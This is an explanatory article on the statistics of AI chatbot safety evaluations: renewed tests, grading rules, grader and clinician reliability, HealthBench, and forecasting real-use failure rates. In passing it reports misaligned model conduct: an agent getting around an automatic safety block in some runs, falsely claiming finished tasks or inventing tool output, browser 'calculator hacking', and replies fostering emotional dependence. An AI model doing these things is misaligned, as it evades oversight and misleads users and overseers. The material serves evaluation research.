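| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

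On either reading, the model gave the intended safe reply in at most two-thirds of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update. The new rate could be as high as 100%, but if the gain is relative and the old rate was 20%, the new rate is only 30%. The results for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

A model that was already 95% reliable couldn't improve by 50%, so the May tests must have been considerably harder for the models than the October test. ChatGPT hadn't necessarily got worse between them. OpenAI graded the safety summaries separately, in more than 4,000 evaluations, and gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Any later improvement in relevance will be almost impossible to measure on that scale.

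### What renewal does to the trend

A developer that replaces its test whenever models master it will report failures at every release, however safe the models become. Its published error rates depend on both the models and when it last replaced the test, so readers can't use them to track safety over the long run.

Suppose model A fails 30% of the cases in the first version of a test, and its successor, B, fails 5%. The developer then writes a harder version and runs both B and the next model, C, on it. B fails 30% and C fails 10%, so C fails a third as often as B on the same cases. If the developer hadn't rerun B, C could seem twice as unsafe, because the only figure for B would be its 5% on the easier version.

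OpenAI's scores have changed this way even when the test's name stayed the same. The model in each row of the table is nominally the same in both cards.

| Model and test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 of 15 August, emotional reliance | 0.507 (October 2025) | 0.688 (November 2025) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.860 (November 2025) | 0.990 (April 2026) |
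| GPT-5.1 Thinking, violence | 0.930 (November 2025) | 0.800 (April 2026) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, self-harm with simulated users | 0.924 (May 2026) | 0.816 (August 2026) |

The first change, which happened within 16 days, reduced the October update's apparent gain on emotional reliance from 47 points to 30. The last change coincided with a reversal in ranking. GPT-5.3 Instant was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Instant in May and slightly behind it in August.

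Comparing scores from different cards can make a model look far better or far worse than it is. Comparing GPT-5.1 Thinking's November score of 0.860 on non-violent illicit behaviour with GPT-5.5's April score of 0.993 would give a twentyfold drop in failures. In the April table, which includes both models, the failure rate fell only from 1.0% to 0.7%. On violence, the same mistake would show failures more than doubling, while the April table shows them falling from 20% to 15.4%.

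OpenAI changes its policies, graders and cases, and it also tests the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the one it launched. The number of cases seems to have changed too, since the extremism scores in the November card are consistent with a set of 90 cases rather than 53. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi complained that changes of method had made many measurements in that model's card incompatible with earlier ones.

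### Keeping scores comparable

The most direct remedy is to run older models on each new version of the test. Statisticians do something similar when they change a price index's basket of goods, by pricing the old and new baskets in the same month. In the example above, B's results on both versions connect A to C. If a developer multiplied the two improvements, sixfold and threefold, the resulting eighteenfold reduction wouldn't describe how C would do on either version, let alone in real use, because the two factors come from different cases. If the developer built the new version from B's failures, C's gain is also exaggerated.

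OpenAI changed several of its tests of AI agents, then reran older models on them in September 2026. One of these tests begins just after an automatic safety check blocks something the agent tried to do. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one. Because OpenAI published both figures, readers can estimate how much of any later change in results comes from the new test.

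Comparisons between models can mislead when only some of the models have been retested. In the July table for GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 has new scores in seven of the eight remaining categories. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match April's to three decimal places in all eight, so OpenAI apparently copied them from the earlier card. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to be 4.2 points worse than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5's score fell by 4.2 points between April and July, and GPT-5.4's might have fallen as much if OpenAI had retested it. It is safer to compare Sol's score with GPT-5.5's July score, which was 2.8 points lower.

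A developer can also keep a fixed subset of cases, say 200, in every version of the test and grade them the same way each time. The developer could then compare failure rates on those cases across versions, even as the rest of the test became harder. Models would eventually pass nearly all of them, and trainers would have to avoid training on them, but a rise in failures would still show that old mistakes had returned.

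Old models can become unavailable and graders can change, so outsiders also need a record of what each score measured. OpenAI has announced some changes clearly, such as merging harassment with hate and renaming violence as gore. It could also publish a version number, the number of cases and the grader with every score, so readers could see which results they can compare and how many replies a difference is based on.

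## How grading on several conditions changes the score

A model's score also depends on what a reply must do to pass. OpenAI rates each reply in its hard tests on several safety conditions but has not published the full list, so the five conditions below are only an illustration.

Suppose a user hints at suicide, and a grader passes the chatbot's reply only if it gives no method, recognises the risk, responds with care, points to real help and does not encourage dependence on the chatbot. If the chatbot meets each condition 97% of the time and the failures are independent, about 86% of replies (0.97⁵) pass and 14% fail. If a reply that misses one condition always misses all five, only 3% fail. The real failure rate is probably between the two, because a chatbot that hasn't recognised the risk is also unlikely to mention a crisis line.

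Requiring each reply to meet all five conditions can make a test better at detecting progress. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate on every condition. On a test with one condition, failures fall from 3% to 1.5%, and a developer needs about 1,530 replies per model for an 80% chance of detecting the change. On the test with five independent conditions, failures fall from 14.1% to 7.3%, and the developer needs only about 320 replies per model for the same chance.

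But the failure rate now depends on the number of conditions. If there were ten independent conditions instead of five, and the model still met each one 97% of the time, 26% of replies would fail, although the model would be no less safe.

### Requiring, averaging and weighting

A grader can combine the conditions in other ways. The table scores three hypothetical replies under four rules. The weighted score gives a reply 10 points for containing no method, 4 for recognising the risk, 3 for pointing to help, 2 for care and 1 for not encouraging dependence.

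| Reply | All five required | Average | Weighted by severity | Nothing harmful in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, names a crisis line, but also describes a method | Fail | 80% | 50% | Fail |
| "I can't help with that" | Fail | 40% | 55% | Pass |
| Caring and alert to the risk, but mentions no source of help | Fail | 80% | 85% | Pass |

Requiring a reply to meet every condition gives all three replies the same score, although only one of them could directly help someone die. Averaging gives that reply 80%, the same as one that only left out a phone number. Weighting the conditions gives these two replies different scores, but the result depends on the weights. If leaving out the method were worth 8 points instead of 10, the reply with the method would score 56% and the curt refusal 50%, which reverses their order.

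Published tests use several of these rules. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical tests, includes one that gives partial credit and another, PhysicianBench, in which a model must pass every checkpoint in a case. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a compromise in which a reply can earn partial credit but scores zero if it contains a safety-critical error.

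*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. A grader reads a whole conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover five dimensions of the chatbot's behavior, which are whether it detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive and keeps to the limits of an AI. Within each dimension, the most serious questions come first, and the first problem found decides the rating. The test reports a rating for each dimension but no overall score.

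The failure rate depends heavily on how the ratings are combined. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier version of the test to 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the main model grader's 450 ratings, five per conversation, 98 (22%) were for a high potential for harm. Fifty conversations got that rating for failing to guide the user properly to human care, so at least 56% of conversations would fail if every dimension had to be free of serious problems. The grader found information about suicide methods in only two conversations, about 2%.

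### Two standards in OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI reported its October 2025 results using two standards. In the system card addendum, a reply counts as not_unsafe if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. In the accompanying post, OpenAI counts replies that comply with the desired behaviour in its taxonomies. A curt refusal to a suicidal user might meet the first standard but not the second, which also requires the chatbot to recognise the user's distress, respond with care and guide them towards help.

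OpenAI published these not_unsafe scores in the addendum:

| Category | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-5 of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Exploitative sexual content | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
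| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |

The post and the addendum appear to report the same results for mental health and emotional reliance, but they describe them differently. The post's figures, 27% and 92% for mental health and 50% and 97% for emotional reliance, are the addendum's scores with the last digit dropped. OpenAI's policy in these areas may disallow anything short of the desired behaviour, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

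The self-harm figures in the post and the addendum don't match. The post reports a rise from 77% to 91%, but the August model scored above 80% on both of the addendum's self-harm sets, so no weighted average of those two scores could be 77%. The post's test must have used different cases, a stricter standard or both. Failures fell by about 60% on the post's test, compared with 47% and 44% on the addendum's sets, and readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from the standard.

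The October estimates of live use took full compliance with desired behaviour as their standard. Readers who compare those falls of 65% to 80% with not_unsafe scores may therefore mistake the effect of a different standard for the effect of moving from hard cases to ordinary ones.

### Replies, messages and conversations

Even with a fixed standard, a failure rate depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If 1% of a model's messages fail independently, a 20-message conversation has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, chance of containing at least one failure. If the failures are instead confined to 20-message conversations in which every message fails, only 1% of conversations are affected.

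OpenAI uses different units for different tests in its GPT-5.5 system card:

| Measurement | What OpenAI counts |
|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Whether the final reply in a saved conversation breaks policy |
| Tests with simulated users | The share of the model's messages that comply with policy |
| Forecasts from representative conversations | The expected share of all the model's replies that break policy, based on one new final reply per conversation |
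| Jailbreak tests over several turns | Whether the model avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts |

Any unit of grading can make the score misleading. Grading only the final reply misses a dangerous answer three messages earlier. Measuring the share of messages that fail counts 20 failures in one conversation the same as one failure in each of 20 conversations, though the risk to the people involved may be very different. Counting conversations with any failure penalises long ones, because each additional message is another chance to fail.

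Grading the whole conversation can also reveal a problem that no single message contains. Belli and colleagues describe a reply that is acceptable once but harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the risk.

OpenAI's measurement of factual errors in GPT-5.5 also depended on whether it counted claims or whole replies. In conversations where users had reported mistakes, the company found that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each reply.

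### How far clinicians agree

For its October 2025 update, OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists grade more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations. OpenAI reported that the new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on mental health (677 replies graded), 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm (630) and 42% fewer on emotional reliance (507). The automated tests compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5, so their much larger gain on mental health doesn't contradict the clinicians' 39%.

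The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. This much disagreement can make two models look closer than they are. Suppose each reply has a correct rating and clinicians make independent mistakes at the same rate. Agreement of 74% would then mean that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time, and a true difference of 5 percentage points between two models would shrink to about 3.5 points in the clinicians' ratings.

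Chance variation could easily hide a difference that small. If 677 replies were split evenly between two models and about 30% were undesired, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. The study can therefore detect a large improvement but not a difference of two or three points. Random grading mistakes would also make a large improvement look smaller. A true fall from 30% to 15% would appear as a fall from about 36% to 26%.

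Raw agreement also makes clinicians look more consistent than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. If two clinicians each called 30% of replies undesired at random, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of them. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. For 74% agreement, kappa would be (0.74 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each clinician called only 15% undesired, they would agree on about 74% by chance alone. OpenAI described its clinicians' reliability as fair but didn't publish a corrected figure or the rates needed to calculate one.

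The gap between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance differed widely in two other studies. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model grader and two experts judged whether a counsellor's replies were harmful. The grader matched the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, the corrected figure, was only 0.33 to 0.39. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, and their corrected agreement was 0.77 on a similar scale. The clinicians had spread their ratings across four categories, which made chance agreement less likely.

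Clinical training alone doesn't produce such consistency. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 the researchers considered barely acceptable, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. One psychiatrist's ratings could be consistently higher than another's, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews suggested the psychiatrists applied different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the user engaged.

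If so, the psychiatrists disagree partly about which conditions matter most, and averaging their ratings may produce a compromise that none of them holds. This kind of disagreement also weakens the assumption that clinicians' mistakes are random. A model could gain points without becoming safer if its style suited the philosophy most of the clinicians share.

Narrower questions may help raters agree. In an early trial of VERA-MH, clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension, according to *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). Bentley and colleagues got much better agreement with a form that divided the dimensions into 30 specific items. They had also trained the clinicians, who all worked for Spring Health, and given them feedback during the study, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the form. Even then, the most common disagreement was between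 the best rating and the worst.

### Mistakes by model graders

Suppose 2% of a model's replies truly fail, and a model grader wrongly fails 3% of good replies and misses 10% of bad ones. In 10,000 replies, the grader catches 180 of the 200 failures and wrongly fails 294 of the 9,800 good replies. The measured failure rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and most of the replies marked as failures are good.

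The table shows what the same grader would report on ordinary replies and on a hard set if a new model halved the true failure rate.

| | True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies, old model | 2% | 4.7% | |
| Ordinary replies, new model | 1% | 3.9% | 18% |
| Hard set, old model | 30% | 29.1% | |
| Hard set, new model | 15% | 16.1% | 45% |

False failures, which are good replies that the grader wrongly marks as failures, hide most of the improvement on ordinary replies. They matter less on the hard set because true failures greatly outnumber them, so the measured fall in the failure rate is close to the real one. This is another advantage of hard cases if the grader is as accurate on them, but it may not be, because cases that are hard to answer well are often hard to grade.

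Grading on several conditions can compound a grader's mistakes. If a reply must pass all five conditions, and the grader wrongly fails 3% of good replies on each one independently, a perfect model will score only about 86%.

#### Hateful words in a permitted translation

Grading mistakes can affect published results. OpenAI's grader marked GPT-5.5 as failing when it translated hateful text, although the company's policy permits such translations. The model's apparent failure rate on hard cases about hate was 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI left the score in its table and explained the problem in a footnote.

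Giving both models the same cases and grader doesn't necessarily cancel out this kind of mistake. If GPT-5.4 had refused more of the translations, it would have scored higher for being less helpful. OpenAI didn't say whether that happened.

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process speech, found a similar fault when people checked 500 of its model grader's verdicts. The grader had wrongly failed 43 of the 314 replies that people considered safe, because it judged them by their topic instead of their content. It missed three of the 186 unsafe replies. The grader agreed with people 91% of the time, but on a set where 2% of replies were unsafe, a grader with these error rates would mark about 15% as unsafe.

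#### Evidence on reliability

Model graders are more reliable on some conditions than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six model graders the same GPT-4o-mini replies and asked them six yes-or-no questions about each. One group of replies concerned overt harms such as violence and self-harm. The other concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, and automated decisions about people.

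| Question, for replies in English | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? Overt harms | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is the reply safe? Advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Does the model refuse? Overt harms | 95% | 0.90 |

The graders agreed on the safety of advice no more often than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies as unsafe because it judged such advice unsafe for a language model to give. Most of the other graders usually marked them safe.

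The researchers also read a sample of verdicts by another grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found it better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing what was missing. It passed one English reply that contained no warning but failed its Hindi translation for lacking one. A grader with this weakness would be better at checking a reply for suicide methods than at noticing that it offers no source of help.

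These graders were mostly small or inexpensive models, and newer ones may do better. The study also had no human verdicts to compare them with, so it measured consistency and not accuracy. Bentley and colleagues compared four model graders with clinicians, and the graders agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, with corrected agreement of 0.77 to 0.82. But the graders caught only 77% to 85% of what clinicians rated highly harmful. Each grader gave nearly the same ratings when run five times, so repeating the test would not have found most of the missed cases.

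### HealthBench, a test with published rules

OpenAI's HealthBench lets outsiders see in much more detail how a score is calculated. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped develop it. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open version, documents more than 48,000 criteria, each specific to a conversation. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or as little as −10 if it describes something a reply should avoid, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The grader adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total.

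Inspect Evals gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for advising her to ask a doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that does all four but invents clinical information scores 14 out of 22, or 64%. An accurate reply that only explains why she needs insulin and advises her to ask a doctor about doses scores 9 out of 22, or 41%, so a reply with a serious error can score higher than an accurate but less complete one.

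HealthBench has two smaller sets, Hard and Consensus. Hard contains 1,000 conversations that are difficult for models. Consensus covers 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, so its criteria are less disputed, but it is an easier test. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6 on Consensus and 31.5 on Hard.

The test also measures consistency by generating several answers to the same conversation and keeping the lowest score, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes. The lowest score matters because a user who gets a bad answer isn't helped by the better ones the model might have given. Suppose an answer is equally likely to score 80% or 40%. The average is 60%, but the lowest of four scores averages 42.5%, because all four answers score 80% only one time in 16. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025)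 reports that scores in HealthBench's worst-case measurement fell by a third.

#### Correcting for long answers

Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness. A model can therefore raise its score by writing more, even if the extra text makes the answer less useful. OpenAI estimated this effect by running several models at different levels of wordiness. Since April 2026, it has subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and added points at the same rate for shorter answers.

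The correction reordered the models in the OpenAI card for GPT-5.5:

| Model | Average length in characters | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 went from first to last. The penalty is larger on the Hard subset, at 3.92 points per 500 characters. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives corrected Hard scores of 25.25 for KMed-31B, a medical model, and 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and Sol's about 1,700, which implies that KMed-31B was nearly 3 points ahead before the correction.

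A fixed penalty is a rough remedy because it doesn't distinguish a useful warning from a repeated disclaimer. Tests that check only for disallowed content may instead favor shorter answers, since every extra sentence is another chance to break a rule.

#### What outsiders found when they ran it

Open rules let other people check how much a score depends on how the test is run. Inspect Evals ran HealthBench with GPT-4o mini as the grader and compared the results with OpenAI's. On the full test, GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both. But on 250 cases from Consensus, OpenAI's o1 model had an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in OpenAI's results. On 250 Hard cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of 0.02. The smaller samples may explain part of these gaps. The grader may explain part of them too, although Inspect Evals found no significant difference between three graders when it compared their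 grades with physicians'.

The developer can also make mistakes. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

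## Do hard-case scores predict failures in real use?

A hard-case score is a poor guide to how often a model will fail in use, but a somewhat better guide to whether it will fail more or less often than the previous model. The main evidence is Williams and colleagues' June 2026 study of deployment simulation. They compared OpenAI's hard-case scores, and their own forecasts, with the failure rates they later measured in ChatGPT. All the data are OpenAI's, and the researchers were testing a method they had developed.

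### How the study replays past conversations

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the researchers picked user messages at random from conversations with GPT-5.2. They deleted everything after each chosen message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If they picked the eighth user message in a conversation about a divorce, GPT-5.4 would see eight messages from the user and seven replies from GPT-5.2, and would write the eighth reply.

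GPT-5 Thinking then graded the new replies, using fixed instructions for each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies that failed in each category directly as the forecast. After the release, they graded real conversations the same way, taken from GPT-5.4's second and third weeks of use. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

Eleven of the categories concern disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine concern misaligned conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the output of a tool. OpenAI had comparable hard-case scores for all the content categories except emotional reliance and mental health, which covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The study therefore can't show whether hard-case scores predict how a model responds to users in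 psychosis.

The replay also stops after one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates. That is reassuring for most categories, but a failure that develops because the user reacts to the new model's earlier replies would not show up in a single reply.

### No single factor converts one rate into the other

GPT-5.4's results show that a developer can't get failure rates in real use by dividing every hard-case rate by the same number, so hard cases are not simply a concentrated version of ordinary use. The first two columns of figures come from the study, and the last is the first divided by the second.

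| Category | Hard cases failed | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (graphic descriptions) | 16.9% | 13.7 | About 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | About 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | About 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | About 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | About 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | About 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | About 60 |
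| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The ratios run from 0 to about 1,230, and the categories rank differently by hard-case failure rate than by failure rate in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on hard cases about violence as on those about sexual content, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed violent content. A developer who relied on the hard-case scores would have wrongly concluded that disallowed violent content affected more conversations.

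Hard-case tests can miss failures that occur in real use, most clearly when a model passes every case. GPT-5.4 passed every hard case about non-violent wrongdoing, such as requests for help with fraud, but failed in real conversations at a rate of 11.4 per 100,000, or about 80 times in the study's sample of 700,000. Whatever caused those failures was missing from the hard cases or too rare among them to show up.

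A separate factor for each category wouldn't have worked either. On self-harm, the ratio between the two rates was about 910 for GPT-5, 1,310 for GPT-5.1, 940 for GPT-5.2 and 350 for GPT-5.4. The two rates weight situations differently, so their ratio changes whenever a model improves more in some situations than in others.

Williams and colleagues also tried a more flexible method than a fixed factor. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the three earlier models' results, relating the logarithm of the hard-case failure rate to the logarithm of the rate in use. They used this line to convert GPT-5.4's hard-case result into an expected rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line gave 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate, while simulation gave 12.0. For sexual content, the line gave 53.9, about half the real rate, and simulation gave 92.1.

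For both sexual content and violent wrongdoing, the more often one of the three earlier models failed on hard cases, the less often it failed in real use. With only three points for each fitted line, this may be chance, but a developer using those lines would have expected a model with a worse hard-case score to fail less often in use.

The converted scores were more accurate than simulation in three of the nine categories (harassment, violence and self-harm). For self-harm, they predicted 4.5 per 100,000 and simulation predicted 5.5, while the real rate was 3.7. This isn't strong evidence that the hard cases about self-harm are well calibrated, because the earlier models' rates in use had all been between 5.0 and 5.6. The fitted line was therefore almost flat and would have predicted a similar rate for nearly any score.

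### Whether the two rates move in the same direction

A developer may not need the exact rate if the hard cases at least show whether a failure will become more or less common. The study allows 27 checks of this, one for each of the nine categories at each of the three model changes.

| Changes included | Hard-case scores right | Simulation right |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 16 | 20 |
| The 13 in which the rate in use changed at least 1.5-fold | 7 | 12 |
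| The other 14 | 9 | 8 |

Three of the six larger changes that the hard-case scores missed were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score. The researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. This is fair, since a developer gets no warning from a test on which every model scores perfectly, but a tie is a different fault from predicting a change in the wrong direction. Without the ties, the hard-case scores were right in 7 of 10 instances and simulation in 9 of 10. The two methods then disagree in only two instances, both about violent wrongdoing.

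The extremism results also depend on very few failures. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 means about four failures in 200,000 conversations, and GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 means about two.

Violent wrongdoing, which covers help with violent crime, gives better evidence of a real mismatch.

| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 replies in use | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
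| Hard cases failed | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate in real use fell by 44%, while the failure rate on hard cases more than doubled. The two rates also moved in opposite directions at the next two releases. The 44% fall is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise on hard cases could be. OpenAI didn't publish how many hard cases it used, but if there were 300, the rise would amount to about seven more failures.

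#### Large changes are only known afterwards

Simulation was right in 12 of 13 instances, or 92%, but that figure covers only categories whose rates changed significantly. A developer can't know before release which categories those will be. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains that the figure is limited to these categories, but the key points at the top of the article give the 92% without this condition.

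The developer does know how large a change each method predicts. In the study's published rates, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 instances and got the direction right in 10 (83%). Hard-case scores changed by at least that much in 17 instances and got the direction right in 13 (76%), so the two methods are much closer on this measure. A large change in hard-case scores therefore seems to carry some information about real use, even though small changes carry little.

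None of the 13 large changes concerns self-harm. The rate of self-harm failures in real use was 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7 per 100,000 for the four models, so no release changed it enough to count as large. The hard-case failure rate changed far more, from 5.1% to 7.2%, 4.7% and then 1.3%. The real rate was too steady to test properly whether the hard cases predict self-harm failures, which may be where a developer most wants to know if they can be trusted.

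Some of the mismatches may also have causes other than the test. A failure rate in real use depends on the users, the system prompt and the season as well as the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The company had adjusted system prompts during those weeks, which no test before release could have predicted, and these adjustments account for an unknown part of the variation.

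### How good the simulated forecasts were

Simulation estimated rates better than hard cases did, but it still made large errors. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

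The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, and these differences hardly change between models, so repeating the previous model's rates as a forecast would also give a high correlation. The researchers compared their method with that forecast, scoring each by the probability it gave to the number of failures that later occurred in GPT-5.4's conversations.

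Simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but had no advantage overall. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would favour simulation at least this much about two-thirds of the time. The median error for GPT-5.4, based on the study's figures, was about 1.5-fold for either method. Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, where last year's figure was already close.

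Simulation did not do well on the three subjects closest to users in crisis. All rates in the table are failures per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 rates include a small adjustment for low counts, which raises the self-harm figure from 5.0 to 5.1.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
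| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In all three, the previous model's rate was slightly closer to the actual rate than the forecast was. The differences for self-harm and mental health are small enough to be chance. The rise in emotional reliance is too large to be chance, with about 25 failures in 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 225 in 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Replies that encouraged an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot became 2.5 times as common, and the simulation did not predict any increase.

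#### The 21-fold error

The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the web browser that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Simply using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have given about a third of the real rate. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

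To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in live use, any remaining gap had to come from the technical environment, such as how the browser tool behaved. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the change in conversations alone would have caused errors of up to about 2.5-fold.

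This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay system more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. It also means the published errors don't show the method at its best. The researchers think the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

#### Changes to the forecasts

The researchers registered their predictions publicly before looking at the results, which makes the GPT-5.4 test stronger than the retrospective ones. But they revised the predictions once after the release and corrected errors after seeing the outcomes. The table gives the p-values at each stage. A lower p-value is stronger evidence for simulation.

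| Version of the analysis | Simulation against the previous model's rates | Simulation against converted hard-case scores |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April revision made the simulation more realistic. The later corrections fixed two errors that had made simulation look better than it should have. A programming error had made the converted hard-case scores less accurate, and a copying error had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

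Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and say that the final comparison with hard cases should not count as confirmation, even though its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and their advantage over hard-case scores was not statistically significant. Simulation is a promising way to estimate rates, but the evidence for it rests on one properly registered release.

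### Failures too rare to replay

Replaying ordinary conversations can't substitute for hard cases in finding the most serious failures. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, and the automated search would still have to detect it.

More conversations would help only with situations that already occur. When a developer gives a model a new ability, such as acting on a user's email account, old conversations contain few requests that use it, but a tester can write one on the first day.

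The researchers describe traditional tests as crucial for stress-testing and for capturing tail risks, which are very rare but very harmful outcomes. They don't propose giving up these tests, but they dispute using them to estimate how often a failure will happen. OpenAI says it still uses the hard prompts in its launch decisions.

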